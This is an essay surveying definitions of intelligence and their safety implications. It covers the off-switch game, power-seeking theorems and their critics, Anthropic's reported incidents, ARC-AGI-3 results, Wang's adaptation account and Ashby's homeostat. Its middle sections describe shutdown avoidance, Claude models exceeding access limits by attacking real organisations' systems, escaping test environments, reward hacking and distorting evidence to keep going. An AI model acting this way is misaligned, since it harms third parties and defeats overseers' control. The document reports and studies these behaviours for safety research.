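Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simple game to show how uncertainty could lead a robot to leave its off switch alone. The robot aims to do what is best for a human, but it does not know the value to her of an action it is considering. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or defer by telling her the plan and letting her decide whether to switch it off.

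Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she is perfectly informed, she will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

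Real people make errors. Let *e* be the probability that the human chooses wrongly, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6\times 10(1-e)-0.4\times 10e = 6-10e$$

which is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. At an error rate of 0.5, her decision carries no more information than a lightning strike that may or may not cut the power, and deferring is worth only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model of human error is more forgiving, because their human mostly errs when little is at stake.

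The limit of 0.4 equals the probability the robot assigns to its own action being harmful. The two are equal for other probabilities too, as long as the stakes remain +10 and −10 and the robot thinks the action is more likely to be good than bad. So the robot should defer only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring is better while the human's error rate is |
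|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | below 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | below 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never (equal at zero) |

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But the robot decides whether to defer using its own estimate of how likely it is to do harm. If it is confident and wrong, it will override a person who could have corrected it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a robot that estimates a human's values from what she communicates. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain about her values.

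A robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need for a fine balance between uncertainty and usefulness, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Their result also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision. If it could learn about them in another way, it might do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

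### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The robot in the off-switch game is trying to benefit someone. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what agents would do under a wide range of reward functions, most of which have nothing to do with anyone's benefit. They studied Markov decision processes, which are worlds with a finite number of states where the agent's actions affect which state comes next. Each state carries a reward. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there:

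$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

where:

- $s$ is the agent's current state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for delayed rewards;
- $R$ is a reward function, and $\mathbb{E}_{R}$ is the average over the reward functions under consideration;
- $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward that the agent could collect from $s$ onwards;
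- $R(s)$ is the reward for the current state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it;
- the fraction in front converts the total into a per-step figure.

For example, suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off is stuck in one state, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

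The main theorems compare two actions when the futures open to an agent after one include a copy of all those open to it after the other. For any reward function, under suitable conditions, the action with more options does at least as well as the other in at least half of all possible ways to shuffle the rewards among the states. Since shutdown usually leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, avoiding it tends to be optimal.

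One of Turner and colleagues' examples has four states in which the agent can stay forever, including "off". An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will settle in "off" only if none of the other three is better. Barring ties, "off" has the highest reward in a quarter of the ways to shuffle the four rewards among these states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, therefore raises the guaranteed share of cases in which avoiding shutdown is optimal from half to three-quarters.

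Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that agents can only partly observe most real environments. They also caution that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Critics doubt that counting reward functions reveals much about how an actual agent will behave. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that Sia will be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping her current desires and having more choices later, but he does not find a general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. If Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her. A preference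 for more choices doesn't clearly threaten people either, since a world with other people in it may present more choices. A bias can also be too weak to matter. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to choose either. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

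Thorstad distinguishes between power being useful to an agent, the agent pursuing it, and the agent pursuing it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI will cause catastrophe has to show that AI agents would lack any such restraint, and he thinks Turner and colleagues have not shown this. He also denies that an agent is likely to have bad values just because many bad values are possible. Listing more crimes that he might commit against an old lady crossing the street does not make him more likely to commit one.

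In one example, Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it tends to be optimal. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to how agents would behave. The result depends on how finely someone divides the world into states, much as Legg and Hutter's rankings depend on the choice of reference machine.

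Tarsney defends a more modest version of instrumental convergence. He argues that power is a convergent sub-goal, but that one often cannot say which of an agent's options offers more power without knowing its final goals. He expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive of behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The theorems undermine the common reassurance that a machine would resist shutdown only if someone had built in a wish to survive. But developers cannot use the theorems to estimate how likely a particular training method is to produce a machine that resists shutdown, because they do not choose rewards at random.

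### Whether the argument applies to language models

Language models do not obviously fit this theory. Developers train them to predict text and then to do many kinds of task, without giving them a single objective for the whole world. They also encode a great deal of information about what people want. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it answered no and cited the unnecessary harm. He concludes that we cannot simply assume a superintelligent system would take instructions as literally as the one in Russell's example.

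A language model with no lasting goal of its own can still be part of a system that pursues one. As Tarsney describes, a user states an objective, the model makes a plan, and software carries out the plan and returns the results so that the model can adjust. A model's statements about a goal are weak evidence of how it will act while pursuing it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) reports that its model Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a business evaluation after describing the practice as unethical.

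The assessment mainly concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much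 less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

These incidents resemble the problem Russell describes. The instructions left out limits that people would have wanted, and the models exceeded those limits while pursuing the task. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a service it needed, a small example of an instrumental sub-goal. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. The incidents are evidence of recklessness in pursuing a task rather than of models seeking lasting power.

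Similar behaviour has occurred elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

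To compare models, Anthropic built simulated tasks that no model could complete without crossing a boundary. Some were security exercises and others were ordinary software work.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to escape its test environment during software work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
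| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The percentages do not measure how often customers would see such behaviour, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke it. In every harmful run of the security exercise, the model had also correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where its products also have safeguards that these tests left out.

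Newer models are not always more reckless in these results, and training seems to explain part of the difference between models. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that the main cause is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in ways its developers did not intend. In another simulation, none of eight standard models attacked an outside company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to hack its rewards did so in 38% of runs.

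Training can also teach a model when to stop. Anthropic made some training tasks impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It then scored how far models distorted the evidence to justify continuing, from 1 (best) to 10. A half-trained version of Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2. Further training with a broader set of such tasks lowered the average to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because weak evidence suggested they made it lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

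## Intelligence as adaptation to new situations

Teaching a model when to stop prepares it for situations that its developers foresaw. Some researchers think a system shows intelligence only in situations it was not prepared for. Adaptation-based definitions equate intelligence with how well a system copes with such situations, given limited knowledge and resources. On the strictest version of this view, a chess program that never changes has no intelligence, even if it beats every human.

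### What "insufficient" demands

Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while its knowledge and resources are insufficient. A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has what it needs, mainly time, to carry out that procedure. A computer sorting a list has both, while someone calming a frightened child has neither. The person usually succeeds anyway, and Wang thinks intelligence is the ability to do this.

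Wang requires an intelligent system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open to any task. Every real machine is finite, but Wang means that the system must manage its own limits. His book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of a computer that fails to do this when its disk is full and leaves the user to decide how to make space for a new file. Working in real time means that tasks can arrive at any moment and that answers lose value with delay. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds gives the user nothing after two, and its answer doesn't improve if the user waits longer. Openness means that people can tell the system anything or ask it to do anything, as long as they use a form it can recognise. It has to respond reasonably even if the information contradicts its beliefs or the task is beyond its present skills.

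Openness makes "insufficient" a stronger word than "limited". The economist Herbert Simon had already described human decisions in terms of bounded rationality, which means choosing sensibly with limited information and time. But a system with limited knowledge could still know enough for every task it accepts if it refused all tasks outside its competence, which Wang's definition doesn't allow.

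Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict the future and to decide where to use scarce resources, all within one system's lifetime. The lifetime condition partly answers Chen's objection that a definition based on adaptation would include viruses, since a population of viruses can change over generations without any single virus learning anything. An attempt to adapt counts as adaptation even if it fails. A commuter who takes a road because it has been clear every morning is adapting, even on the day it turns out to be closed.

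On this account, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in machines. Wang thinks the environment determines which is better. Instinct is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, while intelligence is more useful in one that changes, but not too fast. Neither works in a completely unpredictable environment.

Wang has spent decades building the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a program designed to fit the definition. Its inference rules are built in, but it acquires most of its beliefs, goals and skills from experience and can revise them at any time. It treats a belief as more or less well supported by the evidence so far, never as settled. It also divides its time among many tasks according to priorities shaped by experience, so it may handle the same question differently the second time. *State of AI at the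 dawn of 2021* (Hammer and Lofthouse, 2021) describes a robot that used a version of NARS to find and pick up a bottle while learning to avoid obstacles. An ordinary neural network, trained in advance, recognised the objects.

*The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) distinguishes skill, what a system can do at a given moment, from intelligence, how fast its skill grows with experience. By this definition, a program that scores 80 on a test every year is more skilled but less intelligent than one that climbs from 20 to 60 in a year. Among people, skill is a fair guide to learning ability because everyone starts from roughly the same place. It is a less reliable guide for computers because a programmer can build in the answers. Growth is an awkward measure, though, because a system that has nearly mastered a test has little room to improve and would look unintelligent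 for that reason alone.

### Whether resource limits belong in the definition

Legg and Hutter considered adding resource limits to their own definition and rejected this as "either superfluous, or wrong". They gave Wang's definition as an example of a definition that such limits make wrong. They thought that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because resources no longer constrained them. They also argued that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human for having a smaller brain.

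Wang's definition requires a system to cope when it lacks the knowledge or time to solve a problem perfectly. Both the rat and the human could do this, and the definition does not divide achievement by brain size, so the rat is not a good counterexample. The powerful computer is a harder case, but it could still qualify, because if it were open to every task it would still meet problems beyond its power. Only a machine with unlimited resources, such as AIXI, necessarily falls outside the definition. Wang accepts this. He thinks AIXI idealises away a defining feature of intelligence, and that a limited system need not come to resemble an unlimited one as it gets more resources. He adds that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people don't usually regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

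Wang also makes a weaker objection, that in Legg and Hutter's framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. In their playground example, however, climbing the slide changes what the agent can do next, and only the rule by which the environment responds stays fixed.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and Wang's both involve goals. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang describes intelligence as the ability of a system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". For machines that someone could build, the two definitions differ on fixed programs. A program with thousands of excellent skills and no ability to learn could do well on Legg and Hutter's measure, but Wang would not consider it intelligent at all.

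### The 2020 exchange

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on Wang's article in 2020. Some contributors objected mainly to the importance Wang gave his definition. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) accepted it as "a" definition but not "the" definition, because he thinks the field benefits from having several. He also found it less exact than it looks, since readers need two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "insufficient" means. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton (2020) preferred McCarthy's wording, which does not mention resources.

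*Resilient Experts, Fragile Geniuses* (Crosby and Shevlin, 2020) argues that the definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. Resilient experts know so much, and have so many backup methods, that they rarely run short of anything. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light and a running record of their own movements. Fragile geniuses do one difficult thing superbly but cope badly with everything else, such as a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself. Crosby and Shevlin suggest that most people are fragile geniuses, because few could find food or build a shelter without the culture and technology around them. They want the definition to give some weight to the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete.

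The composer is a weak objection to Wang's definition. No known procedure produces a great new symphony, so composing one already means working with insufficient knowledge. The bee's navigation is a stronger objection. Wang could call it instinct, but that would deny intelligence to an animal because evolution had equipped it too well, which many people would find strange.

Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, considered Wang's definition the most important yet proposed. He took its central idea to be handling novelty without help. A person who walks through a city for an hour meets more combinations of circumstances than anyone could list in advance, so an intelligent agent has to work out new courses of action as it goes. He objected that "adaptation" also describes evolution, and even sand taking the shape of a bucket.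 An intelligent agent can be told to wash the dishes without breaking them, or to finish before noon, but evolution cannot accept arbitrary instructions. Thórisson therefore added that the agent, or someone else, must be able to constrain how it adapts.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher, built a formal measure around a similar idea. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, divides Legg and Hutter's definition into two parts. "Achieving goals" concerns skill at particular tasks, and "in a wide range of environments" concerns generality and adaptation. He argues that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. His measure instead rewards systems that turn a little knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that differ from their training. In slightly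 simplified notation, it is

$$I=\underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

where:

- $T$ is one task, and $\mathrm{Avg}$ is the average over all the tasks under consideration;
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that the learner must reach, and $\omega_T$ is the importance that the person using the measure gives to the task;
- $C$ is a curriculum, a course of training that brings the learner to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability;
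- $GD_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the information in a solution that neither the learner's starting state nor the best short solution to the training examples supplies;
- $P_T$ stands for priors, the share of that information that the learner had at the start;
- $E_{T,C}$ stands for experience, the relevant information that the learner receives during training and does not yet have, measured against the same total.

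Suppose two laundry robots learn to fold clothes until each can fold 90% of unfamiliar garments. A full solution contains 100 bits of information. Both robots started with 20 bits and their lessons contain another 30, so each must work out the other 50. One robot learns each lesson the first time. The other keeps forgetting, so its teacher repeats material, and it receives 80 bits in total, counting forgotten bits again when they are repeated. A third robot reaches the same skill, but its maker programmed in 70 bits and its lessons supplied 10, leaving 20 for it to work out. Each robot has a single curriculum, and the task has an importance of 1.

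| Robot | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.45 |
| Mostly preprogrammed | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.225 |

All three robots fold equally well, so a customer might not care which one she bought. The measure ranks them by how well they would probably do on a different task. Because it compares learners at a fixed level of skill, it also does not penalise a system that has little left to learn.

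In practice, nobody can fill in the table for a real system. Chollet measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, so his formula, like universal intelligence, cannot be computed exactly and depends on a choice of reference machine. Someone also has to choose the tasks and how important each one is.

### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

Chollet's practical substitute is a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI, now run by the organisation ARC Prize. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas, such as objects and counting, so that specialised knowledge gives little advantage. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, reports that two people who took the private evaluation set of the first version scored 97% and 98%. For the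 second version, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it. This shows that some untrained people can solve each puzzle, but not that a typical person could solve them all. Wang thinks Chollet's definition overlaps with his own but finds the original puzzles too specialised to use on NARS, because they are entirely visual.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and achieve it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, which makes it a rough stand-in for the experience term in Chollet's formula. For the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

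In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving it with a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same scale, although people can solve all the games.

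ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the next model, released in September 2026, under two harnesses. The standard harness works with any company's model and carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the OpenAI model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Both sets of scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish.

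| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model was the same in both columns, so the gap between the best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, comes from the set-up. Extra effort made a large difference only when Astra's reasoning was not preserved, presumably because the model then had to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes. ARC Prize still reports both scores because they serve different purposes. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter gives a better idea of what the model can do in the products people use.

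If intelligence is defined as adaptation, the higher score is more informative. Adapting means using what has already happened, and a test that deletes most of a system's thinking after each move partly measures how well the system performs without that thinking. But the higher score reflects both the model and its memory setup, so quoting it as a property of the model alone is misleading.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. In a separate experiment that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added modules for fighting guards and predicting patrols.

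These results are strong evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar rules from little interaction. They are an incomplete measure of Chollet's quantity, because counting actions leaves out everything the model had learned before the game began. Someone more interested in resources might also consider that the runs in the table cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, which is one reason ARC Prize does not regard Astra's success as proof of AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

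### Bennett's artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, gives a general reason for not separating a model from its set-up. He says success depends jointly on the software, the hardware that runs it and the environment in which someone judges the outcome. Changing the hardware or the environment can turn success into failure even if the software stays the same, so he considers claims about the software alone pointless. He calls making such claims computational dualism, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. The harness in the ARC-AGI-3 tests, which sits between the model and the game, is a good example of what he means.

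Bennett starts from Wang's definition and tries to make it objective by describing software, hardware and environment as a single system. A system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and at least one more. This comparison avoids the arbitrary weights in Legg and Hutter's measure, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. A bee and a chess program each do something the other cannot, so neither counts as more adaptable. Bennett intends the comparison to cover how quickly a system learns and how much energy it uses.

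His standard for AGI is an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to choose what to investigate, plan useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. The standard is demanding because a scientist works on questions nobody has answered, whereas every ARC-AGI-3 game has a solution that someone designed.

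Bennett predicted that models relying on sheer scale, such as GPT-4, would always struggle with novelty because novel things, by definition, have few examples. Astra's performance in unfamiliar games counts against extending that prediction to today's language models. Bennett could reply that newer models don't rely on scale alone, since he already classified OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 as a hybrid of learned approximation and more structured problem-solving.

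Bennett also rejects the separation between intelligence and goals. He notes that Legg and Hutter's definition implicitly endorses the orthogonality thesis, because it treats an agent's ability and aims as separate. In his account, a system's body already implies some goals, and its purpose is what it does. These goals aren't necessarily good. For instance, a body that needs a lot of electricity might imply goals that conflict with those of its neighbours.

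### Behaviour that changes after testing

Testing a system before deployment is less reassuring if it gets most of its knowledge afterwards. Wang argues that discussions of AI safety must at least distinguish systems whose behaviour is settled during development from those that learn most of what they know, including moral knowledge, from their own experience. He thinks the two kinds cannot and should not be regulated in the same way. Stone, by contrast, wants policy to depend on the sector in which people use a technology. The proposals are compatible, since a hospital regulator could ask whether a diagnostic system keeps learning after approval.

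Testing one copy of NARS is less informative about other copies than crash-testing one car is about others of the same model. Two copies that pass the same test on Monday and then go to different households could behave differently by Friday. Wang's distinction between skill and its rate of growth also implies that two systems might get the same low score on a test of some dangerous ability, one because it will never have the ability and the other because it has not had time to learn it.

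Today's language models fall between Wang's two kinds. Developers usually fix a model's internal parameters before release, but notes, stored memories and earlier steps in a task still affect what it does. The effect can be large. On one public ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels after OpenAI changed the two settings. An evaluator testing for a dangerous skill could likewise miss it if the model's memory was poorly set up. However, the results concern skill at puzzles and are not evidence that a model's aims change as it learns.

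Wang recommends dynamic testing, which measures how a score changes over time. For safety, this would mean retesting systems after periods of real use, with the memories they have built up, and tracking how fast they change. It would catch gradual change better than sudden change, and would detect only differences between one test and the next.

### Goals that drift

According to the instrumental convergence argument, a capable agent will protect its current goals. Adaptation-based designs raise the opposite danger, that the agent's goals will change. In NARS, experience can revise goals, and Thórisson regards the ability to define, compare and change goals freely as a hallmark of general intelligence. An agent could therefore start with a goal its designers approve of and end up with a different one, even if they specified the original goal correctly.

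This can happen because resources are limited. NARS cannot attend to everything, and experience partly determines what it neglects. Suppose a household robot has a rule to keep bleach away from the baby's clothes. If the rule prevents accidents for a year, the robot may come to treat it as a poor use of time. Crosby and Shevlin mention a different weakness in neural networks, called catastrophic forgetting, in which further training sometimes makes a network lose what it learned earlier. A developer who kept training a model on customers' tasks could unintentionally erode its safety training.

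Changeable goals also have the advantage that people can correct them. Hammer and Lofthouse favour agents that learn what their actions cause and keep that knowledge separate from their goals, just as a thirsty animal can find water using what it learned while hungry. An owner could give such an agent a new goal without retraining it. Whether this makes the agent safer depends on who can change its goals. Thórisson's amendment allows both the agent and people to constrain how the agent adapts, but it doesn't specify whose constraints take priority when they conflict.

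### Failure in unfamiliar conditions

Wang defines intelligence by the attempt to adapt, not by the outcome, so a system can fit his definition perfectly and still do harm. He acknowledges that when the future differs enough from the past, a system's adjustments may make things worse. Chen's loan model, which had learned only about young Japanese men, is a simple example.

The security-test incidents that Anthropic investigated can also be read in this way. In Russell's account of fixed objectives, the problem is that the models' instructions lacked limits, and the remedy is to specify the task better. If the incidents are treated as failures of adaptation, the problem is that Claude Mythos 5 kept believing its surroundings were simulated, and models need to be taught to revise their beliefs. Better beliefs might not have been enough, though, since clearer signs that the systems were real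 did little to change what Mythos 5 did.

Learning in use adds a danger, because a system has to try things in order to learn. In ARC-AGI-3, a bad move wastes a few actions. Elsewhere it can be irreversible, and as Hammer and Lofthouse point out, an agent cannot learn anything more after a fatal action. Chollet mentions that one could also judge learners by the risks they take while learning, but his formula counts only information, so two robots could get the same score even if one learned about stairs by watching people and the other by falling down them.

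### Raising a system instead of specifying it

If experience shapes a system's values, its makers might try to provide the right experience. Jordi Bieger, Thórisson and Wang proposed this in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), arguing that nobody can prove an adaptive system safe in advance because its design doesn't fully determine its behaviour. But they argued that any practical system of this kind would begin in a relatively harmless, baby-like state, and they thought a proper education was the best hope of making it safe. The proposal suits NARS, which starts with few skills, so its teachers would have time to notice problems while it was still weak.

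Unlike children, today's leading models acquire broad abilities before most users encounter them, and developers can copy them. If they have anything like a childhood, it takes place during a company's training runs. Anthropic's exercises in accepting failure, which partly worked, are a small example of education at that stage.

Some reasons for doubt also apply to NARS itself. Wang expects a machine to have different experiences from a person's and therefore to behave differently, so lessons that work on children may not work on it. What a system learns from a lesson also depends on its built-in ways of learning, which education can't supply. And a system that keeps learning from new experience after its education is still open to bad influences. For example, a burglar who couldn't get the password to a laundry robot might spend a few weeks teaching it that he was a friend of the family.

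## Intelligence as keeping oneself viable

A viability-based definition ties intelligence to a system's maintaining the conditions of its own continued existence. This provides a standard for judging whether a change in the system is better or worse. Adaptation alone doesn't provide one, since a laundry robot that learns to trust a burglar has also adapted to its experience. Legg and Hutter take their standard from the rewards that an environment supplies, and Wang takes his from the goals that people give a system or that it forms through experience. A viability-based definition finds the standard in the system itself. Food is good for a hungry animal, whether or not anyone is evaluating it, because without food the animal will die. Supporters think this explains why anything matters to an intelligent being, which other definitions take for granted. They can also point out that, until recently,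 every clear example of intelligence was a living thing that had to keep itself alive.

### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked how a brain could be a machine and still learn to behave in ways that benefit its owner. He defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the animal's essential variables, the quantities on which its survival depends, within physiological limits. He rejected defining it as a correct response to a stimulus, because "correct" could only mean what the experimenter thought the animal ought to do. Blood glucose is one essential variable, and should stay between about 0.06% and 0.18%. If it drops below about 0.07%, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. If it rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver takes glucose out of the blood. This is an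 example of homeostasis, which means keeping certain internal quantities within limits because both too little and too much are bad.

Ashby applied the same test to learned behaviour. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may stalk it, sniff it or walk into it, or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat sits where its skin is comfortably warm, moves back when the fire flares and comes closer when it burns low. Ashby thought that much adult human behaviour, perhaps all of it, works this way. He went through a car part by part to show that its springs, brakes and windows protect the passengers' bodies from extremes.

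He explained the kitten's learning as a second layer of feedback. An ordinary stable system corrects disturbances in one fixed way. An ultrastable system also changes its own connections whenever an important variable goes out of bounds, and keeps changing them until the variable stays within bounds.

Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to demonstrate this. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current that depended on its magnet's position, and these currents moved the other magnets. With some connections the magnets settled in the centre, while with others they swung away faster and faster. When a magnet had swung about 45 degrees, a switch in its unit moved to a new setting, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, giving 390,625 combinations. The switches kept moving until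 they reached a combination that brought the magnets back to the centre.

Ashby tested the machine by reversing connections by hand. In one run with a single unit, the first new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back to the centre. He compared this with an autopilot wired backwards to the wing controls. An ordinary autopilot would keep making every roll worse, whereas a homeostat would do so at first but then change its settings until it levelled the plane.

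The homeostat found a working arrangement without anyone telling it which arrangement was right. But it searched blindly, and a real plane might not stay in the air for four attempts. Ashby had also chosen the 45-degree limit himself, and a magnet that stayed beyond it would not have harmed the machine.

In the lecture slides *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, Di Paolo (2006) admires Ashby's account because it does not depend on a task, but finds a gap in the idea of an essential variable. It is unclear how such a variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal, or why it counts as essential if the animal survives. This is a problem for ultrastability, which requires the system to cross a limit and live long enough to change.

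### The viability kernel

One answer is to distinguish being within the limits now from being able to stay within them. A system is viable, in this sense, if it is in a state from which it can go on existing or functioning. Viability makes it possible for the system to persist, that is, to continue existing as the same system over time.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system within its limits for ever. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) credits the concept to the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, and *VBOC* (2023) applies it to a robot arm. For a system that changes in steps, the kernel is

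$$\mathcal V=\{x_0\in\mathcal X:\ \text{some actions } u_0,u_1,u_2,\ldots\ \text{keep } x_t\in\mathcal X\ \text{for every } t\geq 0\}$$

where:

- $\mathcal X$ is the set of all states within the limits;
- $x_0$ is the starting state, and $x_t$ is the state after $t$ steps;
- $u_t$ is the action at step $t$, which together with $x_t$ determines the next state.

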